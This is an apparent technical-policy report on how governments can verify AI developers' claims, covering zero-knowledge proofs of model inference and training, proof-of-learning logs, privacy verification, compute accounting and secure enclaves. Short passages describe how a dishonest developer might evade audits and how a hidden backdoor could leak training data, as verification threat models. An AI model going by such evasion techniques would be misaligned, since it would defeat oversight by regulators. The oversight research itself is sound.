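3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. All that remains is to confirm that a(2, 4)·b(4, 3) is 144. The true values are 9 and 16, so it is.

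If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, c(2, 3) would have been 106. The prover would have had to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at most at two points, so a random k would almost certainly have exposed the false claim.

The verifier needs only the value a(2, 4), not the whole of A, and the commitment lets the developer prove that value. Since B is the layer's input, b(4, 3) becomes a claim about the previous layer, which the verifier checks in the same way. The checks run backwards through the network until they reach the prompt, which the verifier already has. Larger matrices need more rounds, but the number grows slowly, and a sum over 4,096 columns takes 12 rounds.

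The protocol described so far isn't zero-knowledge. The polynomial g depends on the weights, and a regulator who collected enough such polynomials might work out the weights. To prevent this, the prover can commit in advance to a random polynomial m and reveal only the sum m(0) + m(1). The verifier replies with a random number t, and the prover sends m + t·g instead of g. The verifier can still check the sum, but m hides g. Further commitments hide the individual values that remain at the end.

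This masking can take little extra computation. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal puts the prover's added work at about 3% for VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to one common family of proof systems.

The exchange also has to work without a live verifier. Designers usually replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover can't predict the hash before fixing its messages, so it can't tailor them to it.

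### Rounding, softmax and floating-point numbers

The other steps in a language model involve much less arithmetic, but they are awkward to prove. Rounding is the simplest example. Products of whole numbers quickly grow large, so the model has to scale them back down. Suppose it divides 143 by 10 and drops the remainder. The prover can write this as 143 = 10 × 14 + 3, which is ordinary field arithmetic. But 143 = 10 × 15 − 7 is also true, and in the field −7 is the number *p* − 7. To rule out the answer 15, the prover must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 9, which is awkward because a finite field has no natural order. The usual solution is a lookup argument, which proves that every remainder appears in a public table of permitted values.

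Softmax, the function that attention uses to turn scores into proportions that add up to 1, is harder. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Finite fields have no equivalent of raising *e* to a power, so the prover again relies on a table. A single table for scores with 16 binary digits would need 65,536 entries. However, *e* to the power of a sum is the product of the separate powers, so the prover can split each score into two halves and use two tables of 256 entries. The prover still needs many lookups. With 1,024 tokens, each attention unit compares about half a million pairs of tokens, and with 16 times as many tokens, about 256 times as many pairs.

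Most models run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every step. With three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Chips add up thousands of products in whatever order is fastest, so two correct runs of the same model can give slightly different results. Reproducing every rounding step in a proof takes a lot of computation, so most systems instead prove the computation of a quantised version of the model, which uses whole numbers of limited size in place of floating-point numbers.

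Strictly speaking, the quantised version is a different model, and it will sometimes choose a different token. A regulator could accept small discrepancies, but a dishonest company could exploit that tolerance. It seems better for the institute to test the quantised version and for the company to serve that same version.

### Turning single answers into a test score

Proofs of a model's individual answers can together establish its test score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to demonstrate this end to end for many types of model. The developer runs its model on every question in a labelled test set and produces a proof for each answer. Each proof contains a hash of the model's weights, so the verifier can confirm that the same model answered every question. The verifier also has to check that no question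 is missing, because the developer could otherwise leave out questions the model got wrong.

South and colleagues describe several ways to present the result. The simplest is to publish all the proofs with their answers, so that anyone can compute the score. This exposes the answers, which a rival could use to train a copycat model. The developer can instead prove that all the proofs are valid and that the answers add up to the stated score, and publish only that proof. This takes more computation, and the auditor must then check the code that computes the score.

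Hiding the answers also hides patterns in the errors. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces. A government that needs to look for such patterns should ask for the individual answers, or at least a separate score for each group.

The experiments used small models. For a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes. The language models included one with GPT-2's design, which South and colleagues ran on a sample of programming problems. Each token needed its own proof, although many computers could produce the proofs at once. Because proving was slow, South and colleagues suggested sending users the answer immediately and the proof later, or producing a proof only when someone challenges an answer.

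By FlashProve's figures, a test of useful size becomes practical. A margin of one percentage point requires about ten thousand answers. If each answer is 1,024 tokens long, one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip could prove them all in about 26 hours, and the proofs would fill 188 gigabytes. A government institute could easily check them in under three hours on a machine with 24 processor threads, if each thread checked a separate proof and the machine had enough memory.

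Such a test would not keep the institute's questions secret, because in South and colleagues' scheme the test inputs are public and the zero-knowledge proof hides only the prover's secrets. Evaluators with secret questions need something else, such as secure hardware. South and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also reveals the model's general architecture.

### The fall in cost

For years, proving a computation took at least a thousand times as much work as running it. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign was among those trying to make such proofs practical for neural networks. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) presents protocols for verifying a commercial service's predictions and its model's accuracy. Early tools either translated any model into a general-purpose circuit, which was flexible but slow,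 or used a fast protocol designed for one type of model. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a compiler intended as a compromise between these approaches. It breaks a model into standard blocks and combines their proofs in parallel.

In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to prove the outputs of a language model of substantial size. University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a page by zkLLM's developers, reports that proving one inference takes 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights. It attributes this speed to a new lookup method, a special protocol for attention and the use of graphics chips.

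Two years later, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argued in *DeepProve* that zkLLM had covered only parts of the computation, such as softmax, and that a 2025 system called zkGPT had proved only a single token. DeepProve proves every token in a reply. A model normally generates tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it, but once the reply exists, the model can process the whole text in one pass and confirm that it would have produced each token. DeepProve proves this single pass, which takes much less computation than proving the original generation. It combines sum-check with lookup arguments, and checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

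| System | Date | Model | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Up to 13 billion weights | 15 minutes per inference |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 174 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 53–77 tokens a second |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token) | 111 tokens a second |

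The systems ran on different hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. Even so, FlashProve handles tokens about 38 times as fast as DeepProve, on a model that uses about 137 times as many weights for each token. DeepProve can reach 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines, but this closes only a small part of the gap.

In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved a problem that others considered impossible. Its figures come from its own technical post, which noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes and compares with the announcement. Attestable calls them "alpha results" from a single H100. The speed was 53 tokens a second on one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 on a batch of four texts of 4,000. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes (about 4.6 to 8.3 megabytes), and checking one took 0.16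 to 0.65 seconds.

On those figures, Attestable's proofs are smaller and faster to check than FlashProve's, and they cover much longer texts. But the post doesn't name the proof system or analyse its soundness, and as of 12 August Attestable had published nothing that would let an outsider repeat the measurements. A designer can make proofs shorter by accepting a greater chance of error, so a small proof means little without a soundness analysis. The post also lists two limitations in one place, a limit on length and quantised matrix products, but elsewhere calls the quantisation the only limitation. A government shouldn't rely on these proofs until Attestable publishes the method.

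*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a design, on paper, for a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The design splits each large component into small segments, proves them separately and then repeatedly merges the proofs, so the final proof is the same size however large the model is. This would be convenient for the verifier, but the prover would still have to prove every segment.

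### What one FlashProve proof covers

A FlashProve proof covers one request. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a limit of 1,024 tokens of context per request, for the prompt and reply combined. The published speed of 111 tokens a second counts both, since a batch of 24 full requests contains 24,576 tokens and takes about 221 seconds. If 900 of a request's tokens are in the prompt, most of the proving time therefore goes to text that the user wrote.

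FlashProve suits short questions with short answers, but its 1,024-token limit rules out many of the tests that governments care about most. A model that reasons at length before it answers can easily use more than that on one question, and an agent that works on a computer for an hour uses far more. In a long conversation, the earlier messages also count toward the limit.

The prover needs one H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights. The amount of computation FlashProve needs depends on the smaller number. The software also loads the weights in segments, so they never have to fit on the chip all at once. Anthropic used a public version of the model with 4-bit weights, so none of the weights in the test were secret, but the method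 would hide secret weights in the same way.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The verifier downloads 6.5 megabytes once and then 18.78 megabytes for each proof. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no graphics chip.

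Proving still took about 72 times as much GPU time per token as ordinary inference on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary service was at its busiest. A company that wanted to prove every reply would need dozens of chips for each one it now uses, which no large service could afford. If it added 1% to its computing budget for proofs, it could prove roughly one reply in 7,000 to 9,000.

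A regulator can, however, check a company by demanding proofs for only a sample of replies. Suppose it sends requests through ordinary accounts and later demands proofs for 300 of the replies. If the company had used another model on 1% of its requests, the regulator would have about a 95% chance of catching it. The 300 proofs would take one H100 about 46 minutes, so this check already requires little computation. It works only if the company can't recognise the regulator's accounts and treat them differently.

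A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the service usually draws one at random. If a proof covered only the probabilities, a dishonest provider could steer a reply by picking whichever plausible tokens it liked. A provider can rule this out by always choosing the most probable token, or by committing to its random numbers before it sees the prompt, as long as the proof also covers the choice of token. Razzaq describes FlashProve's proof as showing that "the committed model produced those tokens". Before relying on it, a regulator should check the protocol's specification for what "produced" means when the service samples at random.

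Developers have their own reasons to want these proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about a workshop on verifying AI development, mentions protection against insiders who tamper with a deployed model. Before it released FlashProve, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

### How far the Lean proofs reach

A government that accepts one of these proofs is trusting the program that checks it. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's team used Lean to state and prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team then released two verifiers, which agreed on every test proof. The C++ verifier is fast enough for daily use. The Lean verifier is slow, but it is formally guaranteed to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

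There are thus three versions of FlashProve: the one in the paper, the one in Lean and the code that runs. Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. If the running code made fewer random checks than the Lean version, for example, the theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to the running code. Someone has to compare the versions by hand, and the release includes a visual tool to help. A government could reduce the risk from a mismatch by using the C++ verifier for routine work and repeating any disputed check with the Lean one.

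The prover's code has not been formally proven correct, but this is mainly a risk for the developer. Faulty prover code might fail to convince an honest verifier or might leak the weights, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

Even when Lean has checked a theorem, a person still has to confirm that it means what the government thinks it means, as with any specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code gives an important signal only after further tests. Nobody has yet run these tests systematically on much of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, a set of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. The post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug.

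Security proofs can now cover the code that runs, as well as the formal protocol. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol directly from the unmodified machine code of its main implementation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. These results go far beyond the weak early ones that Tan reported for Signal's cryptography library. FlashProve's C++ verifier would be a natural next target, and governments that plan to use it would have good reason to pay for such a proof.

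### What the proofs assume

Freivalds' check and the interactive form of sum-check are sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, because they depend only on how rarely different polynomials agree. The commitment introduces the unproved assumptions, and there are several families of commitment scheme to choose from.

| Family of commitment | Problem that must stay hard | Needs a trusted setup? | Safe from quantum computers? |
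|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves with pairings | Discrete logarithms and related problems | Usually | No |
| Elliptic curves without pairings | Discrete logarithms | No | No |
| Hash functions | Finding two inputs with the same hash | No | Probably |
| Lattices | Finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid | Usually not | Probably |

South and colleagues used Halo2, a proof system that relies on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The discrete logarithm problem is to work out how many times someone added a point to itself, given only the starting point and the result. A large quantum computer could solve it. Pairings, an extra operation on some curves, allow very short proofs, but these proofs usually require someone to generate public data from a secret number and then destroy the number. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

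FlashProve is a hash-based proof system. The prover encodes the data so that any cheating would affect a large share of the entries, hashes them all, and then reveals a few entries that it couldn't choose. Each extra check makes cheating less likely to succeed but also makes the proof larger, which is partly why hash-based proofs take up megabytes. Some designs use fewer checks by relying on unproved conjectures about these encodings, and a regulator should ask whether a system relies on them.

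Replacing the verifier with a hash function also requires assuming that the hash behaves like a truly random choice. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov designed an artificial computation for which a proof system built on sum-check would accept a false result, whichever hash function it used. An ordinary language model looks nothing like that computation, but the attack is still a good reason for a regulator to fix the model's architecture in advance, so that the developer can't submit a program designed to defeat the proof.

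In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. This matters here because a search for a hash collision translates into a 3-SAT problem. But the refutation concerns how running time grows as problems get larger, and it doesn't provide a practical attack on any hash function. For SHA-256, the translated problem has at least tens of thousands of variables. At that size, an algorithm could be much faster than exponential and still take far longer than the 2¹²⁸ attempts of a brute-force search. The result does weaken one general argument that such searches must be extremely slow, so cryptographers will have to work out how long the new algorithms take on real hash functions.

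In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with guidance from human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated form of encryption and digital signature. None of the families in the table depends on RSA. A company might still use an RSA signature to show that a published commitment is its own, in which case a regulator should refuse 1024-bit keys.

A proof that a regulator checked and stored in 2026 would remain good evidence even if someone broke one of these assumptions in 2030 and could forge new proofs, provided that the regulator could show when it received the file. Secrecy has to last longer, because a company can't recall proofs that a government has copied and may still want to protect its weights years later. The company therefore needs to examine a system's zero-knowledge property as carefully as the regulator examines its soundness.

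## Evidence about how a model was trained

FlashProve can show that committed weights produced a reply, but not where those weights came from. Some regulation depends on how a model was trained. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

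Training starts from random weights and repeats one short procedure many thousands of times. The software takes a batch of examples and measures the model's loss, a number that is high when its predictions are poor. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight a little to lower the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

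*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, calls training substantially harder to prove than inference, because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and much of it is random. Length alone rules out the methods that work for single replies. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites Meta's report that training Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100 chips. If a prover could handle training arithmetic as fast as FlashProve handles inference, those chips would need roughly 20 years to prove the run.

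Training involves randomness from the starting weights and the order of the examples, which the developer can record, and from rounding on the chips, which is harder to control. The weights from two runs of the same procedure gradually diverge even when the developer is honest, so a verifier who repeats the training can't require an exact match.

The verifier also arrives too late to observe training, and many different histories could have led to the same finished weights. A developer could even claim that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place.

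### Replaying parts of the run

The simplest evidence is a detailed log that the verifier can test by rerunning some of the recorded training steps. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this into a procedure in *Proof-of-Learning*.

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples and the settings.
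2. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it.
3. The verifier runs a statistical test on the starting weights to see whether they look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and replays the segments with the largest moves.
5. It accepts a segment if its own result lands within a set distance of the developer's next checkpoint. The margin allows for differences in rounding.

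Genuine training tends to change a model's weights in small steps, so any shortcuts used to forge a training record should show up among the largest changes. Logging adds little computation, since developers save checkpoints anyway, but it takes a lot of storage. One checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes.

The developer can keep its data private until the verifier chooses which segments of training to replay, and then reveal only the examples used in those segments. This protects less of the data when training makes several passes through it, because the examples are shuffled differently each time. A verifier that replays a tenth of each pass sees a tenth of the examples after one pass and about 65% after ten.

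Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model, but other researchers later found ways to forge one (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, 2022). Jia and colleagues also designed the scheme to settle disputes over stolen models, in which the forger never trained the model and wants to avoid the expense. A regulator instead faces a developer that did train the model and has the true log to work from. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that to hide what it did, such a developer might pay for more computation than the original run used.

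Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a protocol for this harder case. Their main change was to take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every example *d*, adds a short random number *r*, and hashes the whole list to get a seed:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*)

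A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, which changes both. A developer that later wanted to report a cleaner dataset would therefore need checkpoints that fit a data order it never used.

To test whether the checkpoints fit, Choi and colleagues used the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. They measured this by subtracting the loss on an example from the average loss on examples kept out of training. The difference usually peaked at the first checkpoint after the model saw the example and then faded. The pattern breaks if a developer invents a checkpoint or joins the logs of two runs. Testing 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, so the verifier can check every segment and replay only the suspicious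 ones.

The main experiments used GPT-2, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens. The tests caught every type of forgery the team took from earlier work, and could also detect when a developer had skipped even a small part of the data it reported. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, up to the one billion weights tested, but weaker near the end of training.

Hidden extra data is much harder to find. The memory test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't have the hidden examples to test. Replaying a segment reveals the added data only if the verifier picks a segment that contains some. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays ten at random. A developer would escape about once in a thousand attempts if it added data to half the segments, but 99% of the time if it added data to just one. A large addition to a single segment makes the weights move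 suspiciously far, but a modest one may not. Choi and colleagues therefore say that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

The method has two other limits that matter for current models. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer can't hash that data before the model produces it. It also requires the developer to give the verifier its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, but they leave secrecy mostly to later work. A regulator that wants this kind of evidence has to ask for it before training begins, since a developer can't choose its seed afterwards.

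### Proving the training steps

A zero-knowledge proof of training would cover every segment of the training run while keeping the data and weights hidden. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that the stated training procedure produces that model from that dataset. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, built an early version for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a single layer of weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, reran it on a model with about 1,000 weights. The commitment took about an hour, and the proof then took ten minutes and filled 350 megabytes.

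*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to deep networks with a system called Kaizen, which was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with ten million weights. Kaizen proves one training step at a time, and each new proof also confirms the proof before it, so the last proof covers the entire run. That proof is 1.36 megabytes however long the run was, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second.

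The process is far less convenient for the developer, because each training step took 22 minutes to prove, with only 16 images in a batch. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, as in the GPT-2 experiment, would take 275 days for a network with less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-2.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, takes far fewer steps. A common method called LoRA reduces the work further by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report that generating proofs for LoRA takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds a step, so a thousand steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it takes less than 0.2 seconds. The arithmetic is approximate, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

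The treatment of data may be the most useful part for a regulator. The developer commits to a list of each item's source and licence, and the proof can enforce a quota, such as a limit on how much of each pass comes from one source. But the proof starts from a public model and doesn't cover how that model was trained. It also can't show that the licences on the list are genuine.

#### A design for the largest runs

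Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to extend such proofs to the largest models' pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their design avoids proving every operation.

1. Before the run, the developer publishes commitments to its data, its starting weights and a private description of one training step.
2. During the run, software hashes selected intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices under the auditor's control hash the traffic between machines.
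3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer repeats the step from stored weights and proves in zero knowledge that those entries follow from the committed inputs and match the recorded traffic.

The network devices are needed because the developer produces all the other records and could otherwise invent a consistent log of a run that never happened. Random sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. An error that affects far fewer entries could still go undetected.

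A developer could also commit to a limit on total computation. Each proof would add the operations in its step to a running total and show that the total was still below the limit. Regulators could then check that run against the EU's threshold without relying on the developer's figure.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips round in the same way every time, which they estimate adds 1.6–8.2% for a model with seven billion weights on eight chips. They put the combined proof at about 200 kilobytes. Nobody has built or measured the whole system. The researchers expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen open problems, including how to match raw network traffic to the numbers in the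 model.

The riskiest of these is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, for a network with at least a million weights. They say nobody has demonstrated one. That claim is too broad as stated, because Kaizen did so for ten million weights using finite-field arithmetic, but it seems to hold for the floating-point arithmetic that their design has to prove.

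The proposal also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs that span several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as later extensions, but acknowledge that the first two are increasingly important to the strongest models. Even if the project succeeded on schedule, a regulator would have proofs for only part of how those models are made.

#### Proving the result instead

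Liang and colleagues take a less demanding approach that leaves out the training history. The developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tune the model to those texts.

| System | What the proof covers | Weights | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
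| Logistic regression (2023) | The training procedure | About 1,000 | 10 minutes | 350 MB |
| Kaizen (2024) | Every training step | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB |
| Verifiable fine-tuning (2025) | Every LoRA step | Small added matrices | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | 4–6 MB |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Loss of the finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MiB |
| Frontier proposal (2026) | Sampled pre-training steps | 405 billion | Not measured | About 200 KB (estimate) |

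The times for zkLLMPoT come from timing its main components separately on artificial data, with texts of 512 tokens, and adding the results. The approach suits claims about what training achieved. If a company says it adapted a model to medicine, a low loss on fresh medical texts is good evidence that the adaptation worked, but not evidence about which medical records the company used.

A full proof of the training history doesn't stop a developer from biasing a model through its choice of random seed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) observe in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that this is possible even if the developer then carries out every step correctly. For example, a bank could train a small credit model with thousands of seeds and keep the one that treats a certain group worst. Hashing the data into the seed, as Choi and colleagues do, doesn't fully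 prevent this, because the developer still picks the number *r*. For a very large model, each attempt would require another training run, so the danger is mostly with small models.

Tan and colleagues propose proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one. This works for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl, with no dips other than the bottom.

### Checking a privacy guarantee

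The same kind of shortcut can verify differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data. Let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the training procedure. The guarantee requires that, for every set *E* of possible models,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

With ε = 0.1, adding someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, plus the small allowance δ. Developers enforce this limit by adding random noise during training.

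Outside tests can't confirm that a training service protects the privacy of its training data. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that a service could pass every such test and still release the whole dataset to anyone who submits a secret digital signature. An auditor would have to forge that signature to find the backdoor from outside.

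The developer therefore has to cooperate during training. Earlier proofs required checking nearly every step, so verification took about as many gradient calculations as training. In work that first appeared in December 2025, Bell and colleagues changed the training method to make it easier to check. The developer trains in stages, on half the data, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. In each stage, it finds weights that nearly minimize the loss, then adds noise that it can't choose freely.

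The verifier doesn't need to know how the developer reached the bottom. Near the bottom the slope is almost flat, so a zero-knowledge proof that the gradient is close to zero is enough. An extra term in the loss keeps the bottom from moving much when one person's record changes, and the noise hides the remaining difference. For *n* examples and *d* weights, the verification covers

*n* gradients + *d* × ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ random draws

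where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The experiment used a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels. That comes to 60,000 gradients and 12,544 draws. The fastest known training methods with similar accuracy can need on the order of *n*^1.5 gradients, which would be about 15 million here.

Verification took about three hours on a laptop, compared with roughly 100 hours reported for an earlier method on different hardware. But the training itself took less than 20 seconds on a graphics chip. Verification involves fewer gradients than training, but it takes longer because checking a gradient in zero knowledge is far slower than computing one.

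The method works only if the loss is convex and has a limit on how steep it can get, which excludes ordinary deep networks. The work required also grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Bell and colleagues suggest using the method to fine-tune only the last layer of a network on private data. A hospital might use it to show patients that a simple model built on their records is private, but nobody could use it to train a large language model.

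### Claims that something did not happen

Many of the claims that matter most to outsiders are negative, such as "we did not train on this book". With a complete proof of training, a developer could show that its weights came from a committed dataset, then prove that no document in that dataset contains the book. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a similar two-stage audit, in which auditors ask questions after the developer has proved where the weights came from.

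Someone still has to define what counts as training data containing the book. A search for the exact text would miss a translation, or a summary written by another model trained on it. The proof must also cover all training from the initial random weights onward. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that supplies training data, considers a developer that trains first on data it scraped in private and then on the trust's data. A log of only the second stage would not show the scraped data.

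An unusually low loss on a text suggests that the model has memorised it, but Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests of a finished model can't reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was in the training data. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee that may be enough for some purposes, because it limits how much any one record could have affected the model. Bell and colleagues can also verify that a developer has approximately removed a record's influence from a finished model, but only for simple convex models.

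Proof about one training run doesn't show that there were no others. A developer could train two models, prove everything about the first and not disclose the second. Methods for checking a model's identity could reveal the switch if the developer served the second model to the public, but not if it used that model only internally. Shavit likewise notes that when companies publish records of their training runs, this doesn't prove that they have no others.

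The only general way to rule out a secret model is to account for the developer's computing power. If the developer's chips were busy with known work all year, those chips can't also have trained a secret model. Shavit's scheme, which nobody has built, would check this by inspecting a sample of chips.

Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory and record a hash of them. The developer would have to produce a training log that explained every hash an inspector found. A registry would track who owned each chip, so that inspectors would know which chips to sample. The number of inspections needed would depend mainly on what share of the chips a secret run would use.

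1. At full speed, that much computation takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips running for a year. This is 0.314% of the total.
2. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that it saves at least one in a month. A random monthly inspection therefore finds evidence with probability *q* of about 0.3%.
3. To find evidence with probability *p* = 90%, inspectors need log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) inspections, or about 770 over the year.

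A copy saved before the run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, so the calculation applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Larger runs are easier to catch. Sixty inspections would be enough for a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, but a limit the size of GPT-3's training run would require about 24,300.

Another approach is to add up the declared work and compare it with the total work the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests estimating that total with sensors outside the chips, and says that declared uses should ideally account for all of it. The same 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 3.9% of a month, or 0.32% of a year. Even an account that covered 99% of the year would therefore leave enough time for three such runs.

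Real accounts will have gaps of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of chips that repeat some calculations during training to save memory, and so perform more operations than the declared job strictly requires. A developer could hide other work in the difference. Limiting the connections between groups of chips avoids this problem, because a poorly connected group can't take part in a large training run, whatever else it is doing.

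Even a perfect account covers only the chips that someone has counted. Ansari notes that cloud companies' billing records leave out chips a developer owns, and that a customer can split its work between providers. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who tries to disguise the training. Shavit thought a complete registry of new chips was feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make them in 2023. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by then, and governments may not be able to locate them all.

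## Evaluations run inside secure hardware

A government needs tests to learn what a developer's models can do, because an account of the developer's chips doesn't show this. Zero-knowledge proofs of the test results would hide the developer's weights but not the evaluator's questions. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can hide both. It is a part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read it.

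Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so they can run ordinary programs. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to assure customers that nobody can read what they send to an AI model. Governments could therefore adapt technology that companies have commercial reasons to build.

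### Checking the machine before sending secrets

Suppose the institute in the opening case wants to put its secret questions to the company's secret model.

1. The company and the institute agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions, mark the answers and release only the score. Each side computes the program's hash.
2. A machine starts the program in an enclave. As the code loads, the chip hashes it. The result is the program's "measurement".
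3. The program generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the public key. The signing key traces back to a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed report is an attestation.
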